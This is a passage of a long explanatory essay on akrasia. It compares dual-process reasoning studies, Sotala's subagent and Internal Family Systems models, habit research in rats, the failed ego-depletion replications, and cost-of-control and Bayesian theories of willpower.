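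Some of the problems set a stereotype against a statistic. For example, a group contains 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and a person picked at random from it is "strong". The standard correct answer is that this person is probably a technician. Other problems set belief against logic, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow. Averaged over the four experiments, the answers were as follows:

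| First answer | Final answer | Statistical problems | Logical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8% on the statistical problems and 87.6% on the logical ones had been correct from the start. Neither the time limit nor the dots made this less common. De Neys reports that later studies found the same pattern in the bat-and-ball problem and in decisions about moral dilemmas and sharing money.

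Each problem had only two possible answers, so some people could have been right by luck. To check this, Bago and De Neys compared these results with those on control problems, in which the stereotype agreed with the statistic or the belief with the logic. On these, people were right both times in 91% of statistical cases and 73% of logical ones, so they weren't all guessing. About 60% of participants were also consistent, showing the same pattern on every statistical problem that involved a conflict. Only 35% were consistent on the logical problems, so some guessing is more plausible there.

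A fast right answer doesn't have to come from logic either. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* suggests that people may respond to surface features, such as how lopsided the numbers are. Someone who sees "995" and picks the larger group has used a shortcut, just like someone who hears "strong" and picks the boxer, though the first shortcut happens to give the textbook answer.

De Neys acknowledges that these experiments can't completely rule out deliberation. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds deliberation takes, so its defenders can always reply that 3 seconds was enough.

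### What the two pictures predict

The two-system picture predicts that bias will appear when people can't or don't deliberate. This is partly true. In a large study that De Neys cites, pressure that limited deliberation reduced accuracy on a range of classic bias problems from 62% to 52%. But people under pressure still got about half of the answers right, which is hard to explain if right answers depend on deliberation.

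On Sotala's picture, people are biased wherever their strongest automatic response is wrong, so bias should depend heavily on what they have learned. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* gives an example. Its writer hates effortful thought but sees the answers to two similar puzzles immediately, having trained their intuitions about ratios and exponential growth, yet still has to stare at the bat and ball for a minute. Practice does not reliably produce such intuitions, though. When Raoelison (2019) had people solve many versions of the problem, most stayed biased. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) used 100 versions in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* and found that those who did learn were as likely to do so through sudden insight as through careful thought.

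The pictures also differ on whether effort removes bias. In the two-system picture it usually should, while Sotala expects it to help only people who already know a better procedure. In the experiments by Bago and De Neys, people who started with a wrong answer corrected it only about 15% of the time on the statistical problems and 11% on the logical ones. These rates may understate how much effort can help, because people who have unlimited time don't necessarily use it. Those who changed their answers took longer over the second one, while those who kept their answers were quick and confident. We can't tell how many of the confident people would have found their mistake if they had looked for it.

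The evidence is clearer on whether two intuitions can conflict. In the usual two-system account, conflict begins only when slow thinking produces a second answer, whereas Sotala's account allows fast processes to conflict with one another from the start. Many studies have found that even people who give the biased answer are slower and less confident than on control problems, including when pressure keeps them from deliberating, though some studies have not found this. Bago and De Neys also describe an experiment in which participants only had to judge whether a conclusion was believable. Logic was irrelevant to the task, but people were slower and made more mistakes when the conclusion's logical validity conflicted with its believability.

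The evidence therefore counts against the simple account in which System 1 makes the mistakes and System 2 corrects them. It gives much less reason to prefer Sotala's model to an updated dual-process theory, such as the one Bago and De Neys themselves propose, in which several intuitions of different strengths compete and deliberation sometimes changes the result. The evidence also doesn't show that the competing processes are agents.

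None of these problems involves akrasia, either, because someone who answers "10 cents" believes it. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* comes closer by applying the two-answer method to tests of self-control. In one of them, the Stroop task, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the color of the ink. Their right answers are often fast too, rather than corrections of an earlier mistake. If resisting temptation works the same way, Maud may not be overruling anything when she gets up on time. But the Stroop task doesn't require people to resist something they want to do, as getting out of bed does.

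## How competing parts produce akrasia

People usually give up a bad strategy once they see a better one. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala gives two reasons why they sometimes don't. Some part of the mind may treat the better strategy as dangerous, or the old behavior may be a strong habit. Either way, several systems support different actions at once, and the person takes the action with the strongest support.

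### Protectors and exiles

The idea that a part can veto a good plan comes from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. IFS therapists describe three kinds of troubled part. An exile holds the memory of a painful event that the person could not cope with at the time, such as a romantic rejection. A manager keeps that pain from surfacing, for example by stopping the person from asking anyone out. A firefighter reacts once the pain surfaces, perhaps by getting the person drunk after a bad date. Therapists call managers and firefighters "protectors".

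In the British Psychological Society's interview *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, an IFS practitioner explains that therapists generally approach the protectors first. Therapists honor these parts for their service without telling them to change, then ask what they are guarding and negotiate permission to approach the exile.

One of Sotala's early objections to IFS was that a painful event is only information to the brain, so a mind has no reason to protect itself by splitting. He answered this in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) by designing an imaginary robot that has to learn from experience without destroying itself.

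When its sensors register a lot of damage, the robot permanently stores the situations that came just before. It uses these memories to train a "fear model", which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly. But by the time the fear model reacts to a hot stove, the robot is already near it. So a manager program learns which actions tend to set off the fear model and blocks them early, while a firefighter program gets the robot away once the fear has started. The stored memory corresponds to the exile, and is kept apart from the rest so that the robot can't forget it.

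These programs act by voting on what enters the robot's workspace. At each step the robot picks one of the proposed contents at random, with chances in proportion to the votes. It carries out an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps, so intentions are easy to block. Suppose the intention to cook breakfast has 60% of the votes and must win three draws in a row. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The opposing manager can block the intention by voting for anything else. The robot would then seem forgetful, or mysteriously uninterested in breakfast, and would describe itself that way. Sotala strongly suspects that overactive managers are the main cause of many forms of procrastination.

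Another flaw in the design is that managers learn to prevent fear, which is different from preventing harm. For example, someone who leaves a bill unopened has stopped the worry but still owes the money.

Sotala acknowledged that he had little evidence for IFS itself. In 2019 he found few peer-reviewed studies beyond pilot work. He took the model seriously because he had come across things that he later learned it predicted.

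### How protectors pile up

Sotala's main example is Eric, who grows up in a home where disagreeing with people is unsafe. His protectors develop in three stages:

1. One protector makes Eric agree to whatever people ask. This works while he lives at home.
2. As an adult he says yes so often that he has no time for his own needs. Saying no still feels unsafe, so a second protector steers him away from situations where people might ask him for something.
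3. People sometimes ask anyway, and he still agrees. A third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything important.

Eric sincerely means to keep his promises and can't understand why he doesn't. Each new protector in his mind deals with trouble that an earlier one causes. Removing the first protector would be simpler, but the part of him that plans ahead doesn't know what that protector is guarding against and can't overrule it. Waiting for the planning part to find a better solution might also be dangerous.

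Sotala thinks most people get by with a tower like this and a few minor neuroses. The tower fails when almost any mistake may bring punishment, or when someone moves into surroundings that the old protectors don't suit. One protector then sets off another, and the person has no room left to plan. The other remedy is to revisit the painful memories behind the protectors, so that the old danger no longer seems current.

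The third stage is the least convincing, because someone who takes on too much work will get tired whether or not the tiredness protects them from anything. If a protector causes Eric's exhaustion, it should lift when people stop making requests, even if he stays just as busy with his own projects, whereas if overwork causes it, he should need rest. Eric is an invented case, so we can't use his story to decide which explanation is right.

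### Bids for control of the body

A person can't lie on the sofa and walk out of the door at the same time, so the brain must choose one set of movements. Much of this selection probably happens in the basal ganglia. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) write in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that these structures are widely believed to help select learned actions, but they consider the standard theory of how the structures learn from reward incomplete. Sotala likewise warns that researchers only partly understand what happens when someone gives in to a compulsion.

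Sotala uses a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others, in which many brain systems send the basal ganglia signals, which Sotala calls bids, for or against an action. A strong bid causes the basal ganglia to inhibit the competing systems, which weakens their bids further, until one action dominates. In his example, someone is eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park when two velociraptors charge in. Until then, the hunger system has been winning, which has kept the threat system inhibited. Now the threat system sends a much stronger bid, the basal ganglia inhibit the hunger system instead, and the person runs.

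In Sotala's version, a bid depends partly on how confident a system is that an action is best. The brain also weights the bid by how important that system's concern is at the moment. Protectors' bids get extra weight because the outcomes they guard against were once catastrophic. Sotala compares the result to an expected utility calculation, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value.

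As an illustration, suppose that each bid equals confidence times weight, and that a bored person can either look at their phone or go for a walk. The numbers are arbitrary and don't come from any measurement:

| System | Supports | At first | After vivid imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone habit | Phone | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Planner | Walk | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Concern for health | Walk | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
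| Total for the walk | | 2.1 | 3.4 |

At first the phone wins 2.7 to 2.1, even though two systems favor the walk. Then the person vividly imagines becoming fit and strong. According to Sotala, this can bring in systems concerned with health, as long as the person believes the habit will have this effect. The walk now wins 3.4 to 2.7. In this example the imagery has to raise both the confidence and the weight, because higher confidence alone would bring the walk only to 2.5, and higher weight alone only to 2.6.

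We can add a protector that opposes the walk, perhaps because a neighbor once humiliated this person in the street. If its weight is 10, a confidence of only 0.2 lowers the walk's score by 2 points to 1.4, and the walk loses again. A protector could therefore keep someone indoors because of a slight suspicion.

### When a habit takes over from a plan

The phone habit wins here because it has a large weight. To explain where that weight comes from, Sotala draws on research on two ways of controlling behavior. Goal-directed control chooses an action by predicting its outcome and how much that outcome is worth. Habitual control produces a response directly when a familiar cue appears.

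Researchers can tell the two apart by making a reward less valuable. They train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and then check whether it still presses. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace the logic to two old theories of learning. If the rat presses because it expects food, as Edward Tolman's theory implies, it should press less when it no longer wants food. If past rewards have attached the response to the lever, as Edward Thorndike thought, it should keep pressing.

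After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, but after very long training they keep pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, keeps rats sensitive to the food's value however long they train. Damage to certain prefrontal areas makes even lightly trained rats behave habitually. Goal-directed and habitual control therefore depend on partly different circuits.

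Redgrave and his colleagues list other conditions that favor habit. One is a predictable task, which is why an experienced driver can hold a conversation until someone steps into the road. Another is stress, which calls for fast reactions. The timing of rewards matters too. Rats form habits more readily when they earn food for the first lever press after some interval than when they earn it for, say, every tenth press, because pressing faster gains them little when they have to wait out the interval.

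In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that control goes to either the planning system or the habit system, whichever is more certain of its predictions. Planning makes good use of limited experience and adapts at once when an outcome loses its value, but it takes a lot of computation. A habit uses a stored estimate, which takes little computation to look up but needs many repetitions to become reliable. The planning system is therefore more certain early in training, but after enough repetitions the habit system becomes more certain and takes over, as it does in overtrained rats. Other researchers have proposed that the brain weighs the benefit of planning against the time it takes, and their theory predicts many of the same results.

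Sotala extends the proposal from two controllers to many subsystems. He suggests that the brain tracks which of them predict best in each kind of situation and gives their bids more weight. This would explain why people can sometimes drop an old habit quickly. If the new behavior is clearly better, a few trials show that the planner was right. Where the comparison remains uncertain, the brain falls back on what has worked before. He lists four conditions that produce this uncertainty:

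1. **Experience against hearsay.** Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the evidence that it does harm comes from studies, which are harder for the person to check.
2. **Immediate against distant rewards.** The further away a reward is, the more can happen to prevent it.
3. **Variable results.** Looking at the phone usually leads to a duller time than letting one's thoughts wander, but occasionally it turns up an article that is better than anything the person would have thought of.
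4. **Results that depend on the situation.** The phone is excellent for escaping uncomfortable thoughts. The relief strengthens the habit, which then also appears when the person is merely bored.

The first two follow from the rule that the more certain controller wins, because they make the planner's predictions less reliable than the habit's. The third is harder to derive, because if the results of looking at the phone vary, the habit's own estimate should also be uncertain, and we can't tell from the rule which controller loses more certainty. Sotala needs his further assumption that the brain falls back on old responses when in doubt. The fourth requires a habit that can't distinguish two similar situations, which is plausible for a response to a simple cue.

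Most of this applies to Maud. She has felt relief hundreds of times after hitting the snooze button, but the benefits of getting up early come later and on some days don't come at all.

The proposal by Daw and colleagues gives less support to the idea of parts with separate goals than Sotala's use of it suggests. Their two controllers both estimate how much reward an action will bring but calculate it differently, so their estimates can conflict even though both serve the same goal.

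### Whether "not convinced" explains a failure

Sotala concludes that "Akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do." We say that we know a change would be good, but in his view only some of our subsystems think so, and the mind as a whole still favors the old behavior. People change when the mind as a whole considers the new behavior sufficiently likely to be better, no heavily weighted protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try something new.

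If akrasia means acting against one's own better judgment, dividing a person into parts raises the question of whose judgment counts. In Sotala's model, Maud's belief that she should get up is one bid among several, and when she stays in bed she does what the whole system favors, so Sotala can say only that the planner's bid lost. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that someone can rationally do what they think is best for "part of me" while recognizing that it is not best for "me". The second standpoint is more comprehensive, so Sebo can still say that the person acted against their better judgment.

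These explanations can also be circular. If we infer from Maud's staying in bed that her mind was unconvinced, we have only described her failure again. The toy example is open to the same problem. Had the person picked up the phone despite the vivid imagery, we could say that the weight of health had risen only to 1.2, not to 2. The walk would then total 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.68, and the phone would win with 2.7. Anyone who chooses the weights after the fact can fit either outcome, and can always add a hidden protector if the visible systems don't suffice.

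The model becomes informative if we estimate the bids before seeing what the person does. The four conditions let us do this to some extent. They imply that people should find it easy to change when the benefit is immediate and certain, and when they have tried the new behavior themselves, have no strong habit to overcome, and aren't under stress. If people in that position failed to change about as often as people facing distant and doubtful benefits, that would count against the model.

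Protectors need a separate test, because a defender of the model could attribute any such failure to an unnoticed fear. Suppose a student keeps putting off an essay and says, before anyone intervenes, that they dread the teacher's criticism. A researcher could guarantee that nobody will read the first draft. If a protector is responsible, this should help more than removing an equally unpleasant part of the task unrelated to criticism, such as tedious formatting. If both help equally, the student may just dislike the task. Sotala reports no experiment of this kind.

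The rats also show that "convinced" can be the wrong word. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing for unwanted food has plenty of evidence that it is full, but its habit doesn't use that evidence because the habit doesn't represent the food at all. Only further training would change it. If snoozing is a habit of this sort, better arguments for getting up won't help Maud, but moving the alarm clock might.

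### PJ Eby's objection

PJ Eby, who helps clients change unwanted habits and feelings, explained akrasia as the brain activating conflicting motor programs in parallel. When a reader asked whether they could call these programs subagents, Eby said no. He considered agency an unnecessary hypothesis that leads people into predictable mistakes, such as treating parts of themselves as enemies, seeing themselves as victims of those parts, or trying to negotiate with them.

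In the comments on *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* in 2019, Eby argued that dividing a person into smaller people doesn't explain agency, because each smaller person still has it. He also objected that this approach increases the number of parts a theory needs. If someone has 10 sore subjects and 4 ways of reacting to them, such as self-criticism or signaling distress, a theory with a separate part for every combination may need 40 parts. Eby's alternative needs 4 built-in reactions and 10 learned triggers, or 14 elements in all.

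On his account, people find some experiences so painful that anything that keeps them out of mind brings relief, and the relief reinforces it. This produces the same behavior that is attributed to managers and firefighters. He added that people can often disrupt a critical inner voice by imagining the same words in a squeaky tone, which makes more sense if the voice is a memory that triggers a feeling than if it is an agent determined to criticize.

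Eby compared the built-in reactions to muscles, which a person can learn to use at different times but can't persuade to do a different job. He remembered his mother yelling at him for being too relaxed about something important, which taught him that taking a goal seriously means being stressed about it. Trying to calm down didn't help, because being calm broke that rule. He said it helped to find the rule and revise the memory behind it. If he had negotiated with an anxious part instead, he might not have found the rule.

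Eby also warned that anyone can explain any behavior by positing a part that wants it. The "not convinced" explanation risks this circularity. Rules are less exposed to it because a rule has to name a trigger and a response. But a theorist can also invent rules after the fact, so Eby's version needs advance predictions just as much.

### Sotala's reply and his later view of parts

Sotala replied in October 2019 and agreed with much of this. He accepted that taking parts too literally leads people away from better models, and admitted that it had slightly misled him when he described subagents as doing their own reinforcement learning. He said he would now write the IFS essay differently.

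Sotala still defended the word "agent" as shorthand. One can say that a manager looks out for threats and acts when it detects one, or that the brain has stored certain cues with a response, which it produces when the cues appear. Sotala regarded the second as a description of how the first works. He had earlier given the example of a robot with one program that wants to bake cookies, one that wants to touch a hot stove and one that wants to avoid the stove. The cautious program has no interest in cookies, but it learns to vote for baking because this keeps the robot's finger off the stove. Saying that it has allied with the baking program is quicker than describing the history of rewards, and leads to the same predictions about its votes.

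Eby had already answered this with the example of a thermostat. If we think of a thermostat as wanting a warm house, its behavior will confuse us when someone puts an ice cube under it, because it responds only to its sensor, while an agent that wanted a warm house would notice the trick. Describing a mechanism by what it wants is therefore safe only for people who know the mechanism well enough to tell when the description stops working, and people who want to understand their own procrastination generally don't know it that well.

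They also disagreed about which way of talking helps people more. Sotala found that thinking in terms of rules made him want to delete his bad ones, while thinking in terms of parts made him ask what good reason a behavior might have. Eby replied that he could tell clients a reaction was the best thing they could have learned at the time, without invoking a well-meaning part. Both drew on their own experience and that of people they had worked with, and neither had a controlled comparison.

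Sotala's description of parts later moved closer to Eby's. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), he calls them "clusters of beliefs and emotions and values that get activated at different times". They are more than a metaphor, because brain processes do run on their own, but they aren't complete minds.

Sotala's example is an IFS patient with a "confuser", a part that distracts the patient from unpleasant thoughts. Confusion pushed the discomfort out of mind, and the relief reinforced the confusion, as with Hazard's blind spot. Sotala doesn't think that anything in the patient's brain is trying to confuse them. When the therapist asks to speak to the confuser, the patient brings up the learned expectation that confusion brings relief. Other systems in the brain can then compare this expectation with their own information, and if they have a better way to relieve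 the discomfort, the brain may stop using confusion.

On this description, "subagent disagreement" requires much less foresight than the story of Eric suggests. If Eric was once too tired to do something, people let him off, and the relief made the same response more likely, he can learn the pattern without any part of him foreseeing that exhaustion will excuse him from his promises. If his friends stopped accepting tiredness as an excuse, a part that plans ahead could switch to a new excuse at once, while a learned pattern should persist for a while and change only as something else happens to work.

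Sotala nevertheless argues that people get better results by treating parts as if they were people. He suggests that a pattern learned at age six may come with a partial snapshot of the child's mind from that time. In his account, talking kindly to that snapshot "somehow" brings the experience of being cared for into a memory of loneliness. He says he doesn't fully understand how this rewrites the memory.

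## Models of willpower after ego depletion failed to replicate

Many people would explain Maud's mornings by saying that she lacks willpower, without mentioning parts. The strength model, which Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed in 1998, was a popular theory of willpower among psychologists for about twenty years. In this model, self-control runs on a limited supply of energy. Exerting self-control uses some of it up, and the resulting shortage is called ego depletion.

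Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, traces the idea to older studies in which self-control seemed to tire with use, like a muscle. Navy personnel watching screens for enemy submarines couldn't stay focused indefinitely, even though their lives might depend on it. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

### The two-task experiment

To test this, researchers randomly assign people to do either a task that requires self-control or an easier version of it. Everyone then does the same second task, which also requires self-control but is usually of a different kind. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) gives the Stroop task as an example of a first task. One group gets color words printed in conflicting ink colors, and the other gets them in matching colors. If both tasks draw on the same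 supply, the group that did the harder first task should do worse on the second.

In the best-known experiment, some participants had to eat radishes and resist a plate of chocolate. They then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. They gave up after about 8 minutes, according to Simply Psychology's *Ego Depletion Theory*, while people who didn't have to resist chocolate lasted 19 to 21 minutes. The two tasks have little in common, so a shared supply of energy seemed a natural explanation. But people who have just been denied chocolate may also feel that they have done enough for the experimenter.

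### How the effect shrank

Researchers usually report the effect as d, the difference between the depleted and rested groups' averages in standard deviations. A 2010 meta-analysis covered 198 tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* reports that its average was d = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

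That average could be too high if journals mostly publish positive results. With 25 people in each group, a study needs a d of about 0.57 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If journals publish only significant results, the published small studies will show large effects even when the true effect is tiny.

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalyzed the data with this problem in mind. One of their methods fits a line relating each study's result to its precision, then extends the line to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that with this correction, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. In a second meta-analysis, Carter and colleagues added unpublished experiments and used stricter criteria for including studies. They found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test.

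Defenders of the theory criticized these analyses, so researchers collected new data. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, acknowledge that the 0.62 figure came from their own meta-analysis. They then led the first large replication, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, which fixed its methods in advance. Across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, the effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failure to find the effect, using data from Many Labs 3, a large replication project.

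The next big test came from researchers who had themselves published evidence for ego depletion. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on the theory to suggest good tasks and had the participating laboratories rate them. Each of the 36 laboratories then used one of two procedures, with 3,531 people in total:

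- In the letter procedure, everyone first crossed out every "e" on a page. On a second page, the depletion group had to spare some of them, depending on nearby vowels, while the other group carried on as before. The researchers then measured how long people persisted at tracing figures, most of which were impossible to trace as instructed.
- In the writing procedure, people described a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid the letters A and N. Everyone then estimated answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

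People rated the effort and difficulty of the harder versions at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.59 for the easy versions. Yet the effect on the second task was only d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more likely if the effect was zero than if it was around 0.30.

The researchers had excluded 30% of the participants under rules set in advance, for example for making too many errors or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant at d = 0.08. Baumeister complains that an editor had the successful analysis from a mixed replication, apparently this one, buried in a supplementary file. But the paper's abstract reports the result. An effect of this size would mean that a depleted person does worse than a non-depleted one about 52% of the time.

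### Whether the tasks were too weak

Defenders of the strength model reply that most failed replications never depleted anyone's willpower. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that people doing the original letter task first formed a habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The 2016 replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming step. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* answers that people can always find fault with a method afterwards, and would probably not have done so had the results been positive. It also notes that the same procedure had produced an effect of 0.69 in the study that the replication copied.

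Vohs and colleagues restored the habit, and their results fit the defenders' reply poorly in another way. People found the writing task much harder than its easy version (d = 3.09), but it had almost no effect on the second task (d = 0.01). The letter task felt only somewhat harder than its easy version (d = 0.46), but performance on the second task dropped more after it (d = 0.12). The two procedures used different second tasks, and the difference between their results was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that easier tasks deplete more. But greater effort clearly didn't guarantee greater depletion. Defenders can still say that five minutes of hard work doesn't make people tired, and in an exploratory analysis the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue.

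Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested a much longer first task. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding version of the antisaccade task, which requires looking away from something that suddenly appears. They then did a go/no-go task, which requires responding quickly to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was d = 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. The earlier *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used the Stroop task first and found a smaller but significant effect.

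| Replication | First task | People | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | Letter task on a computer | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 12 laboratories, 2020 | Stroop task | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Letter task on paper | 1,216 after exclusions | 0.12 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Writing without A or N | 1,245 after exclusions | 0.01 |
| Dang and colleagues | Antisaccade task, 30–40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31–0.35 |

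Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the matter. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review he contributed to, had already declared the effect well established. He also argues that if the positive findings were luck, there would be as many in the opposite direction. That would be true if only chance were involved, but not if researchers and journals select the results they expect.

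Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked within the theory and later criticized it, also finds the 2025 evidence convincing. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The strength model became famous for claiming that a few minutes of restraint would weaken self-control in general. Most of the more than 1,000 studies of the effect used short tasks of this kind, so he thinks researchers need to retest those studies' conclusions from scratch. He estimates that each new study using the long task would need about 320 people.

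Inzlicht's interpretation fits the numbers better. Both tasks in the 2025 study involve suppressing a quick response to something on a screen, so the long task also doesn't show that different kinds of self-control share one supply. Fatigue still matters outside the laboratory. Inzlicht cites evidence that physicians prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day and medical workers clean their hands less often toward the end of a 12-hour shift.

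Researchers still use the strength model in applied work. *Illegitimate tasks and quiet quitting* (2026), for example, assumes that pointless duties at work drain employees' self-control. But even if a version of the model were true, it would not easily explain Maud's case, since it implies that her self-control should be at its best after a night's rest. It better explains why someone skips the gym after work.

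Baumeister has also changed the theory. Depleted people performed well again when researchers offered them a good incentive, though they were even more depleted afterwards. He concluded that people conserve willpower before it runs out. In this version, something has to decide whether a task is worth the energy, and competing theories are mostly about that decision.

### Effort as a cost

In *What is ego depletion?* (2012), Inzlicht and Schmeichel looked to motivation and attention for the mechanisms behind the effect. In their account, people who have exerted self-control become less willing to exert more and more interested in rewards, but they could still control themselves if they wanted to. On this view, someone who comes home and watches television has a stronger wish to do something pleasant, rather than an exhausted supply of willpower.

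*Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, a later study, supports part of this. Vohs and colleagues tested another part by asking people how motivated they were on the second task, and found no difference between the groups. This result counts less against the theory because the groups' performance hardly differed either. Asking the same question after 40 minutes of the antisaccade task would be more informative.

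Robert Kurzban and his colleagues explain the unpleasant feeling of effort as a response to opportunity cost. Attention and working memory can serve only one demanding task at a time, so using them to write an essay means not using them for other demanding tasks. In this account, the brain estimates the value of the alternatives, and the feeling of effort motivates people to switch to one of them. Writing an essay should therefore feel harder with a phone on the desk than in a cabin with nothing else to do.

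Charney asks in *Can tasks be inherently boring?* whether some tasks are tedious whatever the alternatives. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021), Scott Alexander objects that his brain assigns no opportunity cost to ten hours of a computer game but a huge one to five seconds of putting away dishes. Kurzban could answer that the brain compares immediate rewards, which games supply and dishes don't. But unless we can measure the brain's estimates of these rewards separately, this answer is as circular as saying that Maud's mind was unconvinced.

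Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen turned the weighing of costs and benefits into a formula. As *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* explains, their theory holds that people use cognitive control when its expected rewards justify the effort. For a given amount of control:

expected value of control = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of that control

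More control makes good outcomes more likely but carries a larger penalty, so the brain should choose the amount with the highest expected value. Suppose staying in bed is worth 4 points to Maud, and getting up is worth 10 on an ordinary day and 16 when she has a flight to catch. The numbers are invented, but the penalty rises faster and faster with effort, as models of control often assume.

| Effort | Chance of getting up | Cost | Expected value, ordinary day | Expected value, flight |
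|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Mild | 50% | 1 | **6.0** | 9.0 |
| Strong | 80% | 3 | 5.8 | **10.6** |
| Maximum | 90% | 7 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

With mild effort on an ordinary day, the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6. This is the highest value she can get, so she makes a mild effort and stays in bed half the time. On the day of the flight she tries harder. A single system that weighs effort against benefit can therefore regularly fail to do something it values.

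Control also needs a way to change behavior. In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, which models the Stroop task, a control signal c between 0 and 1 sets the balance between an automatic process and a controlled one. When the word and the ink conflict, evidence for the right answer builds up at this rate:

rate = c × controlled − (1 − c) × automatic

If reading the word has a strength of 3 and naming the ink color has a strength of 1, a signal of 0.5 gives a rate of −1, so the person tends to read the word. A signal of 0.8 gives a rate of +0.2, so they name the color, but slowly.

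*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that this theory can explain control over habits without a little person in the head who does the controlling. The theory assigns the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but researchers still dispute what that region does. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* questions an experiment whose results seemed to favor learning over control as an explanation of the region's activity. The behavioral evidence is more straightforward. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* describes how people respond faster when good performance earns a reward and more carefully when errors bring a penalty, so they adjust control to what is at stake.

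The weak point of these models is the cost of control. Under Alexander's post, Sotala quoted a neuroscience paper saying that modelers included this cost because people obviously behave as if there were one, not because any theory predicted it. The paper considers opportunity costs but finds no obvious reason why they should make people worse at a task before they switch to another. It also considers waste products building up in the brain, which would bring back something like a limited resource. This matters for akrasia because, if control has a real cost, Maud may be right to stay in bed on some mornings, and her judgment that she should get up leaves that cost out.

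### Alexander's Bayesian theory

Alexander used subagents to explain akrasia in 2010, but by 2021 he doubted that approach. He said that reconciling them works much better in therapy books than in real life, and asked what childhood trauma could have made his subagents so averse to doing dishes. His new theory treats willpower as a way of adding up evidence about what to do.

Three processes contribute to the decision. The first is a bias toward staying still, which Alexander calls a prior, the brain's assumption before it considers any evidence. The second favors whatever has brought the most reward in the past. The third is conscious reasoning about the right thing to do. All three send evidence to the basal ganglia, which select the action with the strongest evidence. If a student is deciding whether to do homework or play games, the evidence from reasoning might be that good grades lead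 to a good job, and the evidence from past reward might be that games have always been more fun.

Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, represents how strong the evidence is. Under Bayes' theorem, independent evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so we can illustrate this with arbitrary scores. Say the bias toward stillness counts 1 point against homework, past reward counts 4 against it and reasoning counts 3 in favor. The total is −2, so the student doesn't start. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, which Alexander associates with conscious reasoning. If a stimulant doubles the score for reasoning to 6, the total becomes +1 and the student starts.

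Antipsychotic drugs, which reduce the effects of dopamine, should do the reverse. Alexander reports that at very high doses, which doctors no longer use, patients might sit motionless without getting up to eat. In his theory, even hunger no longer produces enough evidence to overcome the bias toward stillness. People on stimulants fidget and pace because any passing urge is enough to make them move. He also uses the theory to explain why some alcoholics quit only after a disaster. The evidence against drinking must be overwhelming to outweigh an abnormally strong reward.

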